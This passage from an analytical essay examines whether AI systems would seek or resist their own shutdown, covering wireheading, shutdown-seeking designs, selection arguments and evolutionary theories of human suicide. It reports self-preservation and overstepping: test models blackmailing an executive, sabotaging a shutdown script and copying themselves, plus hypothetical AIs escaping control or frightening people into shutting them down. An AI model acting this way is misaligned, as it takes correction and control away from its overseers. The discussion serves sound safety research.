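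The result changes when other things in the environment can alter the agent's code. In a simple version of the model, the agent's program either stays intact and sets the box to give the maximum reward, or turns into a "simpleton" that gets nothing, so the agent is rewarded exactly as long as its code survives. Ring and Orseau show that the best strategy for this agent is the same as for an agent whose only task is to survive.

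The more the agent cares about the future, the more effort it would put into survival. With a discount factor of 0.99, a permanent reward of 1 per step is worth 100. If people have a 1% chance of switching the agent off at each step, the value falls to about 50. Removing that risk would nearly double the agent's expected reward. An AI that had lost all interest in its work would therefore have a strong reason to escape people's control, and could be more dangerous than one that still cared about its work.

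*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* proposes a way to avoid the delusion box. The agent's goal would refer to its model of the world, much as a person might care about their health and relationships and not only about feeling good. The agent would then gain nothing it valued by falsifying its inputs. Everitt and colleagues' chess agent similarly refuses to replace its goal with one that every position satisfies. However, the method needs an accurate model. Someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while trying to dry their hair, and an agent with a bad model could likewise destroy itself by mistake.

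### Finding nothing worth doing

A mind might also switch itself off after examining its goals and finding none worth pursuing. Fisher worries that an AI might ask "Why bother?" and suggests giving it pleasure in discovery, or in the company of others, so that it asks "Why not stay alive?" instead.

Metzinger (2017) develops the idea in the most detail in *Benevolent Artificial Anti-Natalism (BAAN)*. He imagines a superintelligence that respects human values and understands our minds better than we do. It finds that conscious animals suffer more than they notice, and that relieving suffering is more urgent than adding happiness. Since nobody can suffer from not existing, it concludes that future conscious beings on Earth would be better off never existing. Metzinger suggests that people can't accept this because evolution gave them an "existence bias" that makes them do almost anything to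 go on living.

Metzinger presents the scenario as a thought experiment, not a prediction. He accepts that its claim about suffering may be false, or that people could make it false by changing their own brains. Anti-natalists generally argue against having children, not for killing people who already exist.

The scenario is mainly about whether people and animals should exist, but Metzinger adds that a fully rational superintelligence would end itself without difficulty if it saw good reasons to, or if it saw no positive reason to continue.

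A rational AI with a good reason to end itself and no bias against doing so presumably would. But like other agents with work to do, the compassionate AI in the scenario has a reason to keep running. Persuading people to stop having children could take centuries, and wild animals would go on suffering even if it succeeded.

A mind that valued nothing would have no reason to continue, but it would have no reason to stop either. Its behavior would depend on how its engineers had built it. A chatbot that does nothing until someone writes to it would stay idle. An agent might run indefinitely if its program kept calling it until it reported that it had finished, because stopping would require it to do something. The argument that a mind would find its goals empty therefore supports indifference much better than it supports switching off.

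An AI would prefer stopping only if something about continuing were bad by its own standards. In *Why Not Unplug?*, an essay written with ChatGPT 5.2, Spode proposes bad working conditions, in which people give an AI endless and contradictory demands, blame it when things go wrong, and allow it no appeal. These conditions would matter to an AI only if they frustrated something it valued. If they did, continuing could be worth less than zero to it, as in Martin and colleagues' example.

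Spode also considers why people might not want an AI to be able to switch itself off. It could threaten to quit to get its way, or destroy the records that investigators need after an accident. He proposes letting it halt under fixed conditions, with the records preserved. This would be more like an automatic shutoff than a decision about whether life is worth living.

### Building AIs that want to be shut down

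Some researchers would deliberately design an AI to want to stop. Martin and colleagues suggested that an agent with negative rewards could destroy itself once it was able to, before it became dangerous. In *Shutdown-seeking AI*, Goldstein and Robinson (2024) develop this idea further and propose building AIs whose only final goal is shutdown, with an obstacle in the way of reaching it.

For example, people worried about hacking could lock the shutdown button in a safe that the AI could open only by skilled hacking, and promise to open it once the AI had done enough useful work. An AI that couldn't hack would work to get the safe opened. One that learned to hack would open the safe and shut itself down instead of hacking anyone else.

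Goldstein and Robinson see another advantage in making shutdown an AI's goal. An AI told to make a thousand paperclips can never be certain that it has succeeded, so it may keep counting them, or make a million more to be safe, and use up resources that people need. An AI that has shut down can't do this. Nor can it wrongly believe that it has shut down, since anything that holds a belief must still be running.

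The main objection, which Nate Soares and colleagues raised in 2015, is that such an AI might manipulate people into shutting it down. The quickest way could be to frighten them. Suppose the AI values shutdown today at 1 and discounts each day's delay by 1%. A shutdown earned through a year of ordinary work would be worth about 0.026, so an immediate shutdown prompted by a convincing threat would be worth about 39 times as much.

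Goldstein and Robinson don't consider the problem very serious. They note that people can let an AI shut down if they see it trying to take power. That would limit the damage from an open threat, but an AI that expected this response would have more reason to threaten people. The AI's owners would also have a product that stops working whenever it behaves badly enough.

An AI's behaviour would also depend on the details of its goal. An AI that learned to value pressing the button, rather than shutting down, might disconnect the button so that it could keep pressing it. One that wanted only a temporary shutdown might first set up defences to protect itself while it was off. One that regarded all its copies as itself might try to destroy every copy, seriously harming anyone in the way.

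Conitzer adds a useful secondary goal and a second barrier. The inner barrier would be just weak enough that an AI with any worrying ability could get through it to its off switch. A much stronger outer barrier would separate the AI from the rest of the world. For instance, if people feared the AI might gain free access to the internet, they could set up a website that would shut it down as soon as it visited.

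This depends on people guessing correctly which abilities are dangerous and ensuring that each one would let the AI easily reach its off button. It also depends on what they do when the AI reaches it. To get their work done, they might restart the AI behind a stronger inner barrier, and repeat this until the inner barrier no longer gave any warning. Conitzer also worries that even if the safeguard works, people might rely on the AI for years before it manages to shut itself down for the first time.

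### What tests of current models show

In 2025 researchers reported several tests in which models acted against their own shutdown. Boudry describes a simulation in which Claude managed a fictional company's email. Claude learned that an executive planned to replace it that afternoon, found evidence of his extramarital affair, and threatened to reveal the affair unless he cancelled the plan. Palisade Research reported that some models working on maths problems sabotaged a script that was about to shut them down, sometimes after being told to allow the shutdown. Pan and colleagues saw systems detect signs of a coming shutdown and copy themselves.

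Boudry thinks the blackmail was role-play. The scenario contained a threat, a secret and sympathetic colleagues who treated the shutdown as a death, so a model trained on human stories would naturally continue with blackmail. He accepts that a model that can play such a role is still too risky to trust with someone's email.

Role-play explains the maths tests less well, since they contained little drama. A model rewarded in training for finishing problems may instead treat a shutdown script as another obstacle. That would be a small-scale case of Russell's coffee robot, and it would not require the model to value its existence. To show a wish to live, models would need to resist shutdown even after completing their tasks, in plainly worded scenarios, and whether or not another system would carry on the work.

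Scoring such tests is also difficult. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) counts a response as shutdown avoidance if the model raises practical objections to replacing an AI system, such as the risks of the transition or the loss of accumulated knowledge. The system is sometimes the model itself and sometimes another AI tool. A good consultant might raise the same objections because they were true, so a high score could reflect caution about replacing software.

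Models can also choose to stop, in a limited sense. In August 2025 Anthropic allowed some Claude models to end conversations with persistently abusive users, after tests in which Claude tended to leave harmful conversations when it had the option. Leaving a conversation does not switch the model off, since it continues to answer other people and its weights remain on the company's computers. Developers also train models to refuse harmful requests, and ending a conversation is more like a firm refusal than a wish to die.

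A test designed to detect resistance to shutdown will usually miss a wish to be shut down. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (2026) counts pleading against shutdown or asking for a backup copy as resistance. It gives a score of zero both to a model that recommends its own shutdown and to one that leaves the decision to the user. To detect a wish to stop, researchers would have to score recommendations of shutdown separately and check whether the model still made them when the user had good reasons to keep it running.

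## Would selection remove minds that switch themselves off?

If some artificial minds came to prefer switching themselves off, selection might remove that preference. A mind that ends itself before anyone copies it leaves no successors. Later generations would all descend from minds that kept running, and whatever reasoning led the others to stop would disappear with them.

This argument doesn't require any AI to want to survive. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) objects to the instrumental convergence argument because an agent may have other goals, such as respecting human preferences, that conflict with preserving itself. Selection doesn't depend on an agent's goals in this way. If some agents kept running only because of a programming oversight, and left more copies as a result, the oversight would spread.

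### How fast the tendency would decline

Suppose a population contains two types of mind that differ in only one way. One type always lasts long enough to leave its copies, while the other halts before copying in 10% of cases. Each generation multiplies the ratio of self-ending to persistent minds by 0.9. If the self-ending type starts at 99% of the population, the ratio is 99 to 1. For that type to fall to 1%, the ratio has to shrink by a factor of 99 × 99, or 9,801, which takes

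$$t=\frac{\ln 9801}{-\ln 0.9}\approx 87.2$$

generations. The self-ending type therefore drops below 1% in the 88th generation. At one generation a day, that is less than three months.

The more often a type halts before copying, the faster it disappears. A type that halts half the time would make the same fall in 14 generations, while one that halts 1% of the time would take 915.

Selection would not remove the tendency completely if copying kept bringing it back. Suppose 1% of the persistent type's copies turn out to be self-ending, perhaps because retraining has altered their goals, and that no copies change in the other direction. The population then settles at a self-ending share of

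$$q=\frac{u}{s}$$

where $u$ is the share of copies that change and $s$ is the chance of halting before copying. With $u$ at 1% and $s$ at 10%, one mind in ten is always of the self-ending type. If $s$ were also only 1%, selection would be too weak to hold back the errors, and the persistent type would eventually disappear.

Self-copying programs replaced the others in much this way in the experiment by Cicala and colleagues, but those programs had to be running to reproduce, and most AI systems do not.

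### When selection can't help

Selection acts on populations, so it can't stop a solitary mind from switching itself off. If it did so, no rival would take its place. But people could build another, and would probably change the design if the last one had shut itself down. Repeated attempts would form a population spread out over time, with people choosing which designs to copy. Selection would be absent only if nobody were able and willing to replace the mind.

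A large population could also end all at once. Suppose a million minds consider an argument for switching themselves off, and each has a 99.9% chance of accepting it. If they decide independently, about 1,000 will carry on. If they all run the same model and reason the same way, there is a 99.9% chance that they will all switch themselves off.

Selection can make later generations more persistent only if the 1,000 survivors differ from the rest in some way that their copies inherit. If they survived only by luck, their copies would be just as likely to accept the argument as the original minds were. Each survivor would have to leave an average of 1,000 copies to restore the population, which would then shrink just as sharply again.

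The argument also assumes that a mind must keep running to be copied. But when an instance of a current model shuts itself down, the stored weights remain, and the owner can start another instance in seconds. This behavior would make the model less common only if it put off customers or led developers to base their next model on a different one.

Timing matters for the same reason. A mind that switches itself off after making its last copy is as fit as one that runs for another thousand years without helping its descendants. Selection would therefore act only against minds that switch themselves off while they could still copy themselves or help their descendants.

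### When dying helps relatives

Selection can even favour minds that switch themselves off, if doing so helps their relatives enough. Under a rule the biologist William Hamilton published in 1964, selection favours a helpful act when $rB>C$, where $B$ is the recipient's gain in reproduction, $C$ is the helper's loss and $r$ is their relatedness. Hendrycks applied this rule to AIs and people. Relatedness measures how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the gene behind the helpful act. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 1 for clones in a varied population.

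When the act is fatal, $C$ is the number of offspring the individual would otherwise have had. Suppose an animal would have had two more offspring, but its death lets its siblings raise five more in total. The benefit, weighted by relatedness, is 0.5 × 5 = 2.5, which exceeds 2, so selection favours the sacrifice. If the siblings could raise only three more, the weighted benefit would be 1.5 and selection would oppose it.

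An individual with no prospect of reproducing loses little, in evolutionary terms, by dying. Soper (2018), in *The Evolution of Suicide*, notes that members of non-breeding castes, such as those of some social insects and naked mole rats, often die defending their colonies. But self-sacrifice doesn't always evolve, even where it would benefit an individual's genes. Soper describes how the ornithologist Raymond O'Connor calculated in 1978 when a starving nestling could help its genes by dying and leaving more food for its siblings. In practice, nestlings don't do this, and the whole brood starves.

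Cells in an animal's body die for the body's benefit all the time, a process biologists call programmed cell death. In a human embryo, the cells between the developing fingers die, which separates the fingers. Damaged cells can also destroy themselves, which reduces the risk of cancer. Programmed cell death easily satisfies Hamilton's rule, because a body's cells share nearly all their genes and a skin cell has no descendants in the next generation.

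Selection among cells within the body works against programmed cell death. A damaged cell that doesn't respond to the signal to die can leave more daughter cells than its neighbours, and many cancers have mutations that let their cells do this. But these cells normally die with the body. Programmed cell death persists because bodies without it would leave fewer offspring.

### Bacteria that die when infected

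Some bacteria seem to sacrifice themselves when a phage, a virus that attacks bacteria, infects them. *Bacterial defense mechanisms against bacteriophages* describes this response, called abortive infection, as a last resort. In one version, a bacterium carries a toxin and an antitoxin that keeps the toxin harmless. When a phage infects the cell, the antitoxin is lost and the toxin stops the cell from making proteins. The cell dies before it can release new viruses.

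A defence called BstA protects the neighbours of an infected *Salmonella* cell, but not the cell itself. In an experiment reported in *Prophages encode phage-defense systems with cognate self-immunity*, only 1% to 2% of infected cells survived, whether or not they had a working BstA defence. The virus multiplied more than a hundredfold without the defence and failed to multiply with it. An infected cell loses almost nothing by using such a defence, so saving even one identical neighbour would be enough to satisfy Hamilton's rule.

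The neighbours must be relatives. *Phage “delay” towards enhancing bacterial escape from biofilms* argues that a defence that kills its user makes no evolutionary sense for a lone bacterium. In a tight cluster of clones, the defence can protect cells that carry the same genes. If the nearest cells were unrelated, the bacterium's death would protect its competitors instead.

Researchers dispute whether the bacteria kill themselves. Fernández-García and Wood (2023), in *Phage-Defense Systems Are Unlikely to Cause Cell Suicide*, argue that these systems instead slow a cell's metabolism, because viruses multiply less in slow-growing cells. The *Salmonella* result doesn't rule this out for other systems. Infected cells died with or without BstA, so the virus may have killed them. Slowed growth and cell death may also be stages of the same process. Chen, Akusobi and colleagues (2017), in *Environmental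 T4-Family Bacteriophages Evolve to Escape Abortive Infection via Multiple Routes*, describe a toxin that first stops the cell from growing and eventually kills it.

Self-destruction can also spread because it benefits something else. *The Evolutionary Puzzle of Suicide* (Aubin, Berlin and Kornreich, 2013) mentions the parasite *Toxoplasma gondii*, which makes infected rodents attracted to cats. This helps the parasite spread its genes at the expense of the rodent's, because the parasite reproduces sexually in cats. Similarly, a malicious message could spread among AI agents by making some of them shut down and leave their computing power to agents that pass the message on.

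### AIs that stop when they have finished

Hamilton's rule also applies to instances of an AI model, which resemble body cells. An instance that stops when its work is done frees computing power for other instances without harming the weights they share.

People have good reasons to prefer systems that stop when their task is done. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that another system may take over from one that stops, so stopping need not leave work undone. If breeders copy only systems that stop, every system in the next generation will descend from one that stopped. A mild preference would also make these systems dominant. If breeders copy them 25% more often than systems that carry on, the systems that stop will go from 1% of the population to 99% in 42 generations.

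The result depends on what people reward. A market that pays agents by the hour favours those that find reasons to continue. The token market favoured agents that stopped before working out the answer. People can select for stopping at the right time only if they can tell whether the task is finished.

Training an AI to want shutdown could also backfire. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) considers an agent that its developers want to shut down, but that comes to value the steps leading to shutdown for their own sake. Suppose it values shutdown at 1 and each preparatory step at 0.1, with a discount factor of 0.99. Preparing forever is worth 0.1/(1 − 0.99), or 10, so the agent would rather keep preparing than shut down. A developer who saw only the early steps might think the training had worked.

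Like inherited docility, a tendency to switch off after a task might not last if the agents escaped into an ecosystem, because a variant that kept running could go on copying itself.

### Did human minds evolve protections?

Humans are the only animals known to end their own lives deliberately. Soper calls this an evolutionary puzzle because the risk of suicide is partly heritable. In twin studies and similar research, heritable factors account for about 30% to 55% of the variation in risk, or about 17% after excluding those shared with certain psychiatric conditions. Selection should therefore have been able to reduce suicide, yet no known culture is entirely free of it.

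Soper argues that suicide is a by-product of two useful traits. Pain drives an animal to escape whatever is hurting it, and human intelligence lets people understand death. Together, these traits would have endangered almost every adult, so Soper infers that selection must have produced protections against suicide. In *The lure of death* (2018), the psychologist Nicholas Humphrey also traces the danger to the time when people came to understand that death ends the mind.

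Soper expects many of the protections against suicide to be evolved features of the mind, whereas Humphrey stresses culture. In *Why Do So Many People Want to Die?*, an essay republished in the magazine Sapiens, Humphrey supposes that this understanding of death spread about 100,000 years ago among people who had no defences against its dangers, and that religious, legal and civic deterrents came later. He calls suicide a mistake in biological terms, because many of those who die are young and would probably have recovered and done well. He also wonders whether suicide caused some ancient population crashes, but accepts that fossils could not show this.

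Swanepoel and Soper (2025), in *Mental disorders may prevent, not cause, suicide*, describe several layers of protection against suicide. The outermost layer keeps most people fairly happy and hopeful, and helps them recover from setbacks. If severe distress persists, emergency protections take over, which may appear as symptoms of mental illness, such as the loss of energy in depression. They point out that depression is strongly linked to suicidal thoughts but only weakly to acting on them, and that the great majority of people with even the most serious diagnoses do not take their own lives. They still want doctors to treat mental illness and the distress behind it.

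In *Evolution and suicide* (2025), the psychiatrists Riadh Abed and Paul St John-Smith find the general theory persuasive but doubt its claim that severe mental disorders protect against suicide. Suicide is extremely rare before the age of ten, which fits the idea that it requires a mature understanding of death. But they point out that men die by suicide more than twice as often as women worldwide. If severe mental disorders were protective, women should have more of them, yet these disorders are about as common in men, or more common. The theory also predicts more mental illness of all kinds among people with chronic physical pain. Anxiety and depression are more common in this group, but Abed and St John-Smith know of no reports of increased psychotic illness.

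The rarity of suicide is weak evidence for any particular protection, because the theory was designed to explain it. Other researchers doubt that the danger came from understanding death. Gaffney, Adams and colleagues (2023), in a reply to Soper and a co-author, propose that depression and suicidal behaviour evolved as signals of serious need, and that deaths are a rare and tragic result. They cite a review of 36 studies in which about 45% of people who died by suicide had told someone of their intentions, which counts against the view that suicide almost always comes without warning. But they concede they have not yet proved that the behaviour's evolutionary benefits outweighed its disadvantages.

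Thomas Joiner and colleagues instead see suicide as a misfiring of the tendency towards self-sacrifice found in social insects. According to PsyPost's *Is suicide a tragic variant of an evolutionarily adaptive set of behaviors*, they think it occurs when people wrongly conclude that others would be better off without them. This would make suicide a mistaken application of Hamilton's rule, because the person greatly underestimates their value to others.

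### Would artificial minds have such protections?

Soper's theory applies only to minds that both feel pain and understand death. An AI could understand its own shutdown without having anything like pain, and it would then need no protection against switching itself off. The difficult case is an AI for which continuing is bad by its own standards. It would have no ancestors that had survived the same danger, so it would not inherit the protections that Soper thinks humans have.

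An agent's goals might instead keep it from switching itself off. In *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation*, Chin (2026) argues that AI systems resisted shutdown in recent tests because they were pursuing goals, not because they had a survival instinct. This protection would fail if the agent concluded that none of its goals was worth pursuing, which is when it would need protection most.

Language models may also absorb some protections from human writing. *Brain-Type Fenders*, a chapter of Soper's book, describes three cultural barriers to suicide: a taboo that keeps people from considering it at all, doubt that it would end their suffering, and the conviction that it is wrong. People have expressed all three at length in religious texts, novels and laws, so a model trained on human writing will have learned about them. Drexler points out that models can reproduce the patterns of people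 who value their lives, so some of these barriers could plausibly affect how a model responds to an argument for ending itself.

But these barriers may not transfer well. A warning about the afterlife or a reminder of a grieving family doesn't obviously apply to a program with a backup. A model can also describe a belief accurately without acting on it. The protections that Soper attributes to evolved moods would be even harder to absorb, because a text can describe how people's moods recover without giving its reader the mechanism for recovery. Human writing also contains arguments against existence, including Metzinger's.

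Researchers could train models on different collections of text, then give each model the same arguments for its own shutdown, to test how much protection models absorb from the text. They would have to distinguish a wish to continue from ordinary caution about following a stranger's advice.

Selection could favour early humans who were less vulnerable to a dangerous idea, because people differ in temperament and upbringing, and an idea that is dangerous to one person may have little effect on another. Identical copies of a single model would have no such differences, so restarted copies would be just as vulnerable to the argument unless people changed the model or its instructions.
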